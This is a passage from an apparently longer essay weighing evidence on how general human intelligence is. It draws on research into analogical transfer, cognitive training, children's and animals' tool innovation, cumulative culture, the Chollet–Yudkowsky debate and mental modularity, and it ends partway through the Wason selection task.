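Critics objected that stories memorised in a laboratory are a poor guide to ordinary life. People asked to argue for a position produced many more analogies than people in memory experiments, but some may have made up an analogy to suit the argument instead of recalling one. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015) that avoided both problems by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that participants had already seen. The participants had to make a persuasive case in a situation that paralleled one of the films. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only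 the relations matched.

Thirty per cent is well above zero, and surface resemblance is a better guide in daily life than in these experiments, because things that look alike often work alike. The players of the disguised video game assumed as much. Gentner adds that people get better at recalling examples by their structure as they gain expertise in a field, perhaps because the field's technical terms name the patterns that matter.

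Comparing examples also helps. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to help people learn more from a single story by having them summarise it, by stating the principle behind it, or by adding a diagram. None of these worked well. They then gave people two stories with the same solution and asked how they were alike. Many people formed a *schema*, a general description of the problem and its solution, and those with better schemas were more likely to solve the next problem. Stating the principle or adding a diagram also helped a lot when people had two stories.

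Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, found that the benefit of comparing stories was easily lost. Without a hint, 47% of people who had compared two stories solved the tumour problem, against 16% of people who had read and summarised both but not compared them. When another group spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before the problem, comparing made no difference. In that group, 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it, as did 10% of those who had not. Both rates were about the same as for people who had never seen a story. After a hint, these figures rose to 71% and 58%.

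In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak improved unprompted transfer, even after a week's delay and a change of setting. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions about the features that mattered, and reworded the tumour problem to emphasise what it shared with the stories. So people can learn to apply a principle in unfamiliar situations, but they need more teaching than one good example.

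### Do other animals reason about relations?

If we judge how general human intelligence is by comparing it with that of other animals, it matters whether they draw analogies at all. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that only humans reason about relations between relations. Many animals learn relations they can see, such as one object being on top of another. But on this view, only people can ignore appearances and recognise that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, an analogy children grasp before they start school.

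The obvious counterexample is animals' success on a test called *relational matching*. An animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and must choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the first pair is mixed, the animal must choose the mixed pair. Neither choice contains an object from the first pair, so the animal seems to need the ideas of "same" and "different". Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed versions with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets.

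Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks. Researchers can measure variety with *entropy*, which is 0 bits for any number of identical icons and log₂ n bits for n icons that all differ. Two different icons have an entropy of only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0 than the 4 bits of sixteen different icons. An animal that relies on variety should therefore struggle when a sample shrinks to two different icons, but not when it shrinks to two identical ones.

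In a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned to match sets of 16 icons and could do it with new icons. The researchers then cut the sample to two icons. This barely affected the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but no better than chance when they differed. Pigeons, too, find it much easier to tell "same" from "different" with 16 items than with two. Variety also influences people's answers, but most people distinguish sharply between no difference and any difference.

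This is good evidence that passing the test doesn't require an abstract idea of sameness, but weaker evidence that no animal has one, particularly because the experiment involved only two baboons. Wasserman, whose own work on pigeons supplied part of the evidence about variety, thought that Penn and colleagues may have dismissed animals' abilities too quickly (*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, 2008).

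Later work on apes partly supports him. Gentner describes a study by Haun and Call (2009) in which children and apes had to find a hidden reward by matching the positions of containers in two rows. Gorillas, orangutans and three-year-old children succeeded only when something like a tube physically connected the matching containers. Chimpanzees, bonobos and four-year-olds also succeeded when the connection was merely visible. Gentner concludes that analogy is not unique to humans, although humans are better at it than any other species tested.

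Researchers also disagree about where the human advantage comes from. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepted that animals don't reason about relations as humans do, but asked whether the difference might come from symbols such as words rather than from the brain itself. Chimpanzees and young children both do better at relational matching after they have learned symbols for "same" and "different", which fits his suggestion. Suddendorf (2008) pointed out that the gap looks wide partly because our closest relatives, the other hominids, are extinct. He also thought it premature to attribute it all to a single trait.

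These objections bear more on why humans do better than other animals than on whether they do. Humans do better whether the difference is one of kind or degree, and whether it comes from brains or from language. The people who failed to apply the fortress story to the tumour problem were doing badly at something that most animals have never shown any sign of doing.

### Practice that stays where it is

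Researchers have also studied whether practising one skill improves others. Nineteenth-century teachers often defended Latin and geometry as mental exercise that would strengthen memory and reasoning in every subject. The psychologist William James doubted this, and reported in 1890 that learning part of *Paradise Lost* by heart had not made him any quicker at memorising French poetry.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the idea more systematically in 1901. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they were much more accurate. They also got better at estimating the areas of larger rectangles and other shapes, but much less so, and unevenly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share specific elements.

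*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an undergraduate with an ordinary memory who practised recalling strings of digits, which the researchers read out at one per second. At first he could repeat about seven. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could repeat nearly 80. He was a keen runner and learned to remember the digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. But when the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

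He had learned a way to make digits meaningful, but it didn't help him remember letters, so his memory had not improved in general. Yet his memory had been unremarkable to begin with, and none of his ancestors had needed to memorise long numbers. His case shows that a skill can be very narrow, and that an ordinary person can become very good at something even if it has no practical use.

People sometimes fail to carry a skill over to a new setting even when the underlying task stays the same. For *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann bought things from five children aged 9 to 15 who worked at street stalls in Recife, Brazil. The children worked out the cost correctly 98% of the time. In a later formal test with similar problems, the children solved 74% of those that came with a short story and 37% of those that were bare sums.

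One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer wanted four, he started from the price of three, 105, added 30 and then 5, and correctly asked for 140. When he had to multiply 35 by 4 on paper, he answered 200. He multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20, carried the 2, and added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of after. He had already worked out the price of four coconuts but did not use it to catch the mistake.

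Five children are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a much larger study in India found the same pattern. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all could do complicated sums in their heads while selling, but they could not solve equally hard or easier problems in the abstract form that schools use. Memorised prices, help from others and the stress of an unfamiliar test did not explain the difference.

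Banerjee and colleagues also tested 471 pupils at nearby schools who had no selling experience. These pupils did better than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Arithmetic skills therefore transferred no better from school to market than from market to school.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed in 2002 that "far" transfer combines several kinds of distance, so the same case can be near in one way and far in another. Two tasks can differ in their subject, place, timing, purpose and social setting, and in whether people speak, write or use their hands. For the Brazilian children, the subject was arithmetic both at the market stall and in the classroom, but the place, the purpose and the form of the answer changed. In the fortress experiments, the subject changed completely, but people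 stayed in the same room. Holyoak and Koh's students remembered the tumour problem days later and in a new setting, but the new problem had a similar subject.

Barnett and Ceci also distinguish tasks by what they demand of memory. Some tasks only require a person to carry out a method that somebody has pointed out, while others require them to recall the method and recognise that it applies. A hint makes the same difference to the tumour problem. This difference is one reason some researchers report plenty of transfer while others find almost none.

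### Can training make people smarter in general?

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practicing a demanding memory task improved people's scores on a reasoning test. The task exercised *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If the result was right, a few weeks of training could make people better at solving many kinds of new problems. Companies were soon selling brain-training games with similar promises.

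Later results were mostly disappointing. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments. These covered working-memory training, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer. Its effects on reasoning, language and speed were small at best, and so were those of the other programmes.

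Sala and colleagues then corrected for two problems that could have inflated the remaining effect. Some experiments had compared trained people with others who did nothing, so the trained group may have tried harder or expected to improve. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect. After both corrections, they estimated the average far transfer at zero. They also found no true variation between studies, which suggests that no type of programme or age group was an exception.

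This is strong evidence against the programmes researchers have tried. The authors go further and call the lack of transfer an "invariant of human cognition", which is harder to accept because most of the programmes were short compared with the years people spend learning a profession. The findings on comparing stories also show that how people learn something affects where they can use it. Correlations between mental tests do not show that practising for one would improve the rest.

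Schooling lasts much longer than any training programme. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by between 1 and 5 points. A simple comparison of people with more and less education would prove little, since children with high scores tend to stay at school longer. They therefore used three kinds of study that reduce this problem:

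- Studies that took account of people's scores before they differed in schooling gave about 1.2 points per year.
- Studies of laws that made pupils stay at school longer gave about 2.1 points.
- Studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but in different years, gave about 5.2 points.

All three found a benefit, so schooling very probably does raise test scores, but it is less clear that this is far transfer. Intelligence tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach, and pupils spend years answering questions on paper. An earlier study by Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) followed people in Scotland from the age of 11 to 70 and found that education was linked to better scores on particular tests rather than to a rise in one general ability. Schools may help with a wide range of tasks by teaching many specific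 things, each of which helps with similar tasks.

### Analogies in working laboratories

Science seems to offer better examples of far transfer, though the famous ones are a biased sample because historians remember the analogies that worked. Gick and Holyoak mention comparisons of blood circulation to a hydraulic system and of a gas to a crowd of billiard balls.

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended and recorded meetings at several molecular biology laboratories. In 16 meetings he counted 99 analogies, which the scientists used to explain odd results, design experiments and form hypotheses. Only two of the 99 drew on anything outside biology. Most compared one organism with another, or an experiment with a similar one.

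Unlike Gick and Holyoak's students, Dunbar's scientists were experts who cared about the problem and discussed it with people who had different experience. They noticed useful analogies far more readily than Gick and Holyoak's experiments would suggest, but mostly within their own science. Applying a finding about yeast to human cells is more flexible than reciting digits, but much less remarkable than using a war story to solve a medical problem.

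### What weak far transfer counts against

The training studies are hard to reconcile with the idea that studying one subject strengthens a single, general thinking ability. Hassabis's claim does not depend on that idea, because a person may learn each new field readily without one field improving another. Someone who learns Portuguese, then plumbing, then statistics, and takes the usual time over each, has shown no far transfer but is clearly a broad learner. Most transfer experiments start after people have learned the first skill, so they don't test the ability to learn new skills, which is what the dispute is about.

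The evidence weakens the claim that people use what they know in one field to make progress in another. They can do it, and on present evidence they do it better than other animals. But they often fail to do it unless the problems look alike, someone gives a hint, or they already know the field well. This limits how general human intelligence is in practice, though the difficulty lies more in recalling the right knowledge than in applying it.

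LeCun's side can reasonably claim some support from this evidence. The runner with his race times fits Goldfeder and colleagues' view that people are good specialisers. But weak transfer doesn't show that evolution limits what people can specialise in, because a skill can fail to carry over to other subjects whether or not it has anything to do with survival.

Training studies measure whether practice raises a person's score on an unrelated test, so they also miss an ordinary kind of transfer, in which the person uses the new skill to learn something else. Learning to read may do little for someone's ability to solve visual puzzles, but it lets them study law, chemistry or the rules of bridge.

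## How do people build things that evolution never prepared them for?

Someone who can read can also study engineering, and engineers have built many things that none of our ancestors made. People who think human intelligence is general often treat this as their best evidence, and they support it by comparing humans with other animals that build.

### Bees, beavers and the Moon

Honeybees build wax combs and beavers build dams, and both inherit most of the skill. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson reared beavers that had never seen a dam, and they still built solid ones. When he played the noise of running water through a loudspeaker, they piled sticks and mud on it.

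Some animal technology is less fixed. *Tool use as adaptation* describes some species whose tool use develops at a predictable age even with nothing to copy, and others whose members have to learn it alone or from each other. But bees and beavers don't build each other's structures, while people have built versions of both combs and dams and put the designs to new uses. For example, the Apollo spacecraft that carried astronauts to the Moon had walls of aluminium honeycomb.

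The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. Those 66 years span between two and three generations, and natural selection works far more slowly. Suppose 1% of people carried a gene that helped with rocketry, and carriers had 10% more children than everyone else, an enormous advantage. After three generations, the share of carriers would have risen only to about 1.3%.

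A complex new skill would also need many genes at once. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines an ability that needs ten parts, each found in half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for selection to favour the parts strongly. He concludes that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal in a species like ours. If so, the engineers behind the 1969 moon landing had essentially the same mental equipment as their great-grandparents, who had never seen an aeroplane. On the web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say people can build skyscrapers and moon rockets because they can learn about things they were not born understanding.

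### What evolution did provide

This argument shows that people learned the content of rocket engineering, but it does not show that they came to it unprepared. The capacity to learn and to make tools itself evolved, and our ancestors had been making stone tools for more than two million years before anyone built an engine. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) argues that working with technology over that time shaped human bodies, brains and minds.

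LeCun's supporters can say that a rocket is just a very elaborate tool, well within the range of things evolution prepared people to build. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection made our ancestors good at solving problems, but point out that those ancestors rarely had to engineer anything harder than a spear. Much of the work Apollo required, such as calculating an orbit or keeping people alive in a vacuum, has no counterpart in making spears. If people can use the same ability for such different problems, it is a broad ability, whatever it evolved for.

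The Moon landing is weaker evidence about individuals, because about 400,000 people worked on Apollo and they relied on centuries of mathematics, chemistry and metalworking. Researchers have used much smaller problems to find out how inventive one person is.

### A hook from a pipe cleaner

In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) tested children with a tall transparent tube. A small bucket at the bottom held a reward that the children could not reach by hand. They could get it out by, for example, bending a pipe cleaner into a hook and lifting the bucket by its handle.

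Children aged four to seven could recognize a suitable tool for retrieving a bucket, and chose a ready-made hook. But three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make a hook themselves. Rawlings (2022) reviewed this research and reports that fewer than a tenth of British children under five made one. Only about half of seven- and eight-year-olds retrieved the bucket, and almost a third of 11-year-olds failed. Most children solved the task after watching someone else do it, so poor dexterity can't explain the failures.

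Ignorance of the materials does not explain the children's failures either. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports that researchers let some children bend the wire beforehand, so they knew that it was pliable and would keep its shape. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* reports that children also did not fail simply because they thought they weren't allowed to change the materials.

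Growing up with manufactured toys does not seem to explain why children struggle to invent tools. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* describes the same difficulty among children in Bushman communities in southern Africa, who get less direct instruction and more often have to make their own toys.

The University of Birmingham, where Beck works, describes a later study by Whalley, Cutting and Beck in *Paper explores children's tool innovation*. Children who had first used a ready-made hook were much more likely to make one themselves. The researchers suggest that the hardest part may be bringing the solution to mind. This is similar to the problem faced by the students who knew the fortress story but did not think of it when working out how to treat a tumour.

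It is less clear why children improve with age. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* suggests that inventing tools depends partly on executive functions, the late-developing mental abilities people use to plan and control their actions. But when Beck's group compared children, differences in these functions did not predict who would succeed.

*Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* uses the term "innovation gap" for the difference between what children can do and what they can think of doing. A child may have the finger skills to tie a shoelace but be unlikely to work out the knot alone. The hook task probably exaggerates this gap, because it is short and children who fail might find the answer after playing with wire for a week. Still, the hook is a very simple tool, and most young children need someone to show them how to make it.

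### Crows, apes and toddlers

Researchers borrowed the hook task from work with birds. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food. Comparing her with four-year-olds was unfair to the children, because New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs in the wild. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows also bend their tools, so Betty may have relied on a normal behavior of her species. When Whalley and colleagues gave children aged four to seven experience more like the birds' before the test, the children did at least as well as the birds.

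Other animals also invent tools. Some New Caledonian crows have joined separate parts into a longer tool, something only a few captive apes were previously known to do. Some orangutans have bent wire into hooks without being shown how.

Young children and great apes also invent many of the same ways of using tools. In *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016) gave 12 problems, based on how apes use tools, to children aged two to three and a half. No one showed the children how to use the tools, but at least some children used them in 11 of the 12 problems. The children were also more likely to solve the problems that wild apes solve more often. Reindl and colleagues conclude that young children and apes use tools with much the same understanding of objects.

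*A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* uses the term *zone of latent solutions* for what members of a species can work out without help from others. For very young children, this zone seems close to an ape's.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on a wider set of tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

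| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The figures are average proportions of correct responses. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to learn everything else their culture teaches.

The social tasks may have favoured the children, since the experimenters were human and apes might have paid more attention to another ape. We can also infer little about adults from the physical results, because toddlers are at the start of a very long childhood, and no chimpanzee of any age can do what an ordinary ten-year-old can do with a box of tools. The study does suggest that children start to pull ahead by learning from others before they understand objects any better than apes do. This supports neither side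 in the dispute over generality, because a talent for learning from other people is specialised in how it works but may let a child learn almost anything.

### Explorers who starved

ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes how people spread into a wider range of habitats than any other species by developing special tools for each, such as kayaks in the Arctic and fishing weirs in the Amazon. Most scholars credit intelligence for this, but the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives more credit to culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He uses stranded explorers to show how badly people can do without the right culture.

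In 1845 John Franklin sailed from England with two ships to look for a passage through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and in 1848 the 105 remaining men abandoned them and tried to walk to safety. All of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the same region for generations, and knew how to hunt seals through the ice, build snow houses and sew clothing warm enough for the winter. Franklin's men were fit, experienced and desperate, but they did not work out these techniques. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik and his crew did well.

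Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and prepared it in a way that made it much safer. Burke and Wills gathered and ground nardoo themselves but seem to have missed part of the process. They ate plenty of it, grew steadily weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

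Henrich uses these cases to show the power of *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and technology that people build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds to them, which researchers call the *ratchet effect* because a ratchet turns in only one direction. This skill seems to take time to develop. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes an experiment in which young children could not improve on each other's constructions in this way.

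The explorers were sick, hungry and short of time, and Henrich picked cases that ended badly. Even so, these cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that a clever adult can quickly reason out how to live anywhere. They also show that people can learn a way of life very different from their own. Amundsen, a Norwegian sailor, learned in two winters some of what the Netsilik had built up over centuries.

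### A wheel that got faster

Earlier people may have developed the skills that Franklin's men lacked by understanding snow, fur and seals well enough to design good solutions. Or people may have made small changes, often by luck, with others copying whatever worked. In the second case, a technology could improve without anyone fully understanding why it worked. Henrich gives the example of manioc, a root that can cause cyanide poisoning. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, the people who prepare it have learned to follow various steps without understanding the reasons for them.

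In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this idea in Lille, France, with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. The wheel is faster when its weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to spin, and when its centre of mass starts higher up, which gets it moving more quickly.

Students worked in chains of five. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair would be faster.

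The wheels improved a great deal. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve, as the first students averaged 4.6 correct answers out of 10 and the fifth students 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Many theories covered only one of the two causes, and students who received one of these learned more about that cause but less about the other.

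Derex and colleagues concluded that people can improve a technology without understanding why it works. If this is how people developed bows and kayaks, these tools are poor evidence of individual brilliance.

### How much did the students understand?

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud (2019) think that Derex and colleagues used too strict a standard for understanding. A partial or even mistaken idea of how something works can still help a person make good choices. Six-month-old infants, for example, expect an object to stay up if it touches its support at all. This belief is wrong but a useful start, and by nine months they have a better one.

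The students' choices fit this description. The four weights allowed 12^4 (20,736) settings, and each chain could try only 25. Derex and colleagues acknowledged that students concentrated on a promising part of the range rather than choosing at random.

Osiurak and Reynaud propose that cumulative culture depends on *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how physical objects will affect each other. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can use the same principle to cut a board with a saw. People often can't put this knowledge into words, even when they reason well about a tool.

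Some of Osiurak and colleagues' evidence comes from patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Those who struggle with familiar tools usually struggle with unfamiliar ones too, which suggests that people reason about both instead of repeating a memorised movement for the familiar ones. The researchers also ran experiments in which chains of ten people built wire towers or paper aeroplanes. The learners' scores on a separate test of technical reasoning best predicted how much a chain improved, whether people watched each other or talked.

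Derex's test also had a flaw. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that one of the three possible answers, that there was "no difference" between two wheels, was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right equally often would have lost about a third of their marks. Osiurak's team in Lyon therefore built a copy of the wheel and wrote new tests. Högberg and colleagues later ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg.

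| Experiment | Measure of understanding | Result along the chains |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | Ten pairs of wheels, with a "no difference" answer | Faster wheels, no better understanding |
| Lyon | Two tests of 24 questions, with no such answer | Faster wheels and better understanding |
| Gothenburg | Ten pairs of wheels, with no such answer | Faster wheels, slightly better scores |
| Gothenburg | Quality of each person's written theory | Better theories up to the fourth person |

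In Gothenburg, people who built faster wheels also wrote better theories, but they did no better on the original test, which asked them to compare pairs of wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that this test was flawed because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. On their own measure, the written theories, some of the improvement may have come from copying good sentences, because all but the first person in each chain had read the previous person's theory.

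The strong claim that the wheels improved without any improvement in understanding therefore looks doubtful. All three experiments are consistent with a weaker claim, that people can get close to the best design with only a rough idea of why it works. We also can't tell from these experiments how much of this applies to real tools. Högberg and colleagues point out that participants moved the weights with a computer, in a short session that didn't affect their survival, while a hunter handles bows from childhood and needs them for food.

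*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* is not open to the same doubts, because it describes people making actual baskets. Teaching helped, but beginners could make baskets without it, and people who worked alone improved their designs over several attempts. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that technology is more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to each other, and when groups are larger. Social learning seems to speed up improvement, while some causal reasoning by individuals gives people improvements worth copying.

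Reasoning probably matters more when conditions change. A cook who follows each step for manioc without knowing why may not know which steps to keep when she has to prepare a different root. *Shared intentionality* argues that people often have to understand why a technique works before they can adapt it. Copying can therefore only partly explain the Moon landing. Apollo's engineers tested and improved many parts by trial and error, but they had no tradition of landing people on the Moon to copy, so they had to calculate what would happen before anyone went.

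Osiurak and Reynaud describe technical reasoning as a specific ability to reason about physical objects, not as general intelligence. They separate it from the abstract reasoning that many intelligence tests measure. If they are right, engineering draws on at least one specialised ability, which would fit the view that the mind is a collection of modules. But people can apply this ability to any physical object, including newly invented kinds.

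### Is human intelligence stored in civilisation?

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, took the argument from culture much further in a 2017 essay. MIRI quotes him as writing that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". He thought a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have achieved far less than one born today, because they would have had no writing, little knowledge to draw on and few mental challenges. He also claimed that children who grow up in the wild without human culture never develop human intelligence. In his view, there is no such thing as general intelligence, and the human mind is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's mind is specialised in the problem of being an octopus.

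Yudkowsky replied that a brain can depend on its surroundings even if most of its abilities are not stored there. The part of the brain that handles vision develops poorly in a child who sees nothing, but nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have always grown up among other people, so natural selection did not favor minds that could develop without them.

Children who grew up in the wild are poor evidence for either side. There are few well-documented cases, and many of the children had suffered severe neglect or may already have been disabled when they were abandoned. Cases in which either the culture or the brain changes while the other stays much the same are better evidence.

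A change in culture greatly changes what people can do. In the 1930s many people in the highlands of New Guinea still used stone tools and had never met anyone from an industrial society. Some of their grandchildren have become pilots and doctors. Like the explorers and the hook task, this supports Chollet's point that what people achieve depends heavily on what others have already worked out.

Changing the brain also makes an enormous difference. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them signs, but no chimpanzee has gone on to read a manual or repair an engine. Chimpanzees gain little from civilisation because they cannot learn most of what is in it. Yudkowsky points out that they too live within a larger system of bodies, tools and companions, and this has not made them as clever as people.

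Yudkowsky also argues that human minds must have produced all of civilisation's knowledge, because humanity had no outside teacher. He compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. In three days, without any record of human games, it surpassed what people had learned about Go over many centuries. This shows that at least one body of human knowledge can be discovered without a civilisation. But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. People learn from each other partly because a lifetime is too short to learn everything by trial and error.

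He also doubts that adding more people always adds much intelligence. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, with help from strong players. But those people were working on a problem together, while cumulative culture works mainly by passing solutions on over time, as when Kasparov studied the games of earlier masters.

The most direct challenge to generality is Chollet's question of whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. He suspected that it could not, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, mouth and eyes. Yudkowsky allows that the brain's system for controlling movement might be this rigid. But he thinks people at a console could learn to steer a robot with eight flexible arms, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. Nobody has tried Chollet's experiment, but Yudkowsky's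 would be easy to run. If people did well at the console, Chollet could fairly say that they needed a machine designed by others, though they would still have learned to control a body that no human ancestor had.

Osiurak and Reynaud's answer to Henrich and his colleagues also counts against Chollet's view. Henrich's group says that nobody is clever enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in any one habitat. Osiurak and Reynaud agree, but add that everyone is clever enough to acquire each piece of it. The same may be largely true of Apollo. No engineer could have learned everything the project required, but most of the 400,000 people who worked on it grew up before the first satellite reached orbit, and they learned their own parts of the job in a few years.

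## Is the human mind a set of evolved specialisations?

The technical reasoning that Osiurak and Reynaud describe may be a *module*, a mental mechanism dedicated to one kind of input or problem. Some evolutionary psychologists think the whole mind consists of modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem our ancestors often faced. If so, what looks like general intelligence may be a collection of specialised abilities.

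### What counts as a module?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea influential in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he gave:

- It handles a narrow subject, such as faces or speech.
- It works automatically. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
- It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
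- It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. Fodor called this *encapsulation*.
- The rest of the mind receives its results but has little access to how it reached them.
- Its results are simple. It might identify a dog, but not a proton.
- It has its own brain circuits.
- Damage can disable it and leave other abilities intact, as when someone can no longer recognise faces but otherwise thinks normally.
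- It develops in a predictable order and at a predictable pace.

A module needs most of these features to some degree, and encapsulation matters most. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so the visual system seems unable to use what the person knows.

Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning was not, because anything people know might matter when they decide what to believe. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists' estimates of the Sun's age counted against Darwin's theory, because evolution seemed to need more time than those estimates allowed. A module that could use only biological facts could not have taken those estimates into account.

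Later writers who consider reasoning modular mostly avoid this argument by loosening the definition of a module. The philosopher Peter Carruthers allows a module to use some outside information, as long as it cannot use all of it. *Massive modularity*, the claim that the entire mind is modular, therefore usually relies on a much looser definition than Fodor's.

### Why natural selection might favour specialists

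Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argue that our ancestors faced the same kinds of problem for many generations, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. A mechanism specialised for one of these problems can rely on facts that are nearly always true of that problem, which makes it faster and more reliable than a general method. They conclude that natural selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms.

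A general method also has too many possibilities to search. Someone who can choose among ten actions at each of eight steps has 100 million possible plans, and a person who meets a lion has no time to compare them. A mechanism for escaping predators might limit the options to running, climbing and hiding.

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, wrote that computers running general methods of reasoning had not become intelligent despite their speed. That point is weaker now that neural networks with few built-in specialisations can write prose and computer code, though they learn from far more words than any child hears.

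Critics also doubt that a collection of specialised devices would work better than a general device with a library of specialised programs. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) suggest that general abilities could evolve together with biases that guide them. For example, some animals learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, and many young animals pay attention to whatever their mothers are handling. Such biases reduce the number of possibilities an animal has to consider without fixing its whole response.

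The argument from selection shows that a mind needs some built-in guidance, but not that it must consist only of modules. Cosmides and colleagues accept this, and say that people have some general-purpose tools as well as many specialised ones. Their best-known evidence comes from a four-card puzzle.

### The four-card task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the *selection task* in 1966 to study how people test a rule. People see one side of each card in a set and say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, give a standard version and one about drinking.

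| | Letters and numbers | Drinking age |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other | If a person is drinking beer, that person must be over 18 |
| Visible sides | A, B, 2, 5 | Beer, Coke, 24 years, 16 years |
| Correct choice | A and 5 | Beer and 16 years |
| People who get it right | Fewer than 20% | More than 50% |

Only a card with an A and a number other than 2 would break the first rule. The A might have the wrong number on its back, and the 5 might have an A, so those are the two cards to check. The 2 cannot break the rule whatever letter it has, yet most people choose either A and 2 or just A. The drinking problem has the same logical structure, but most people see that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

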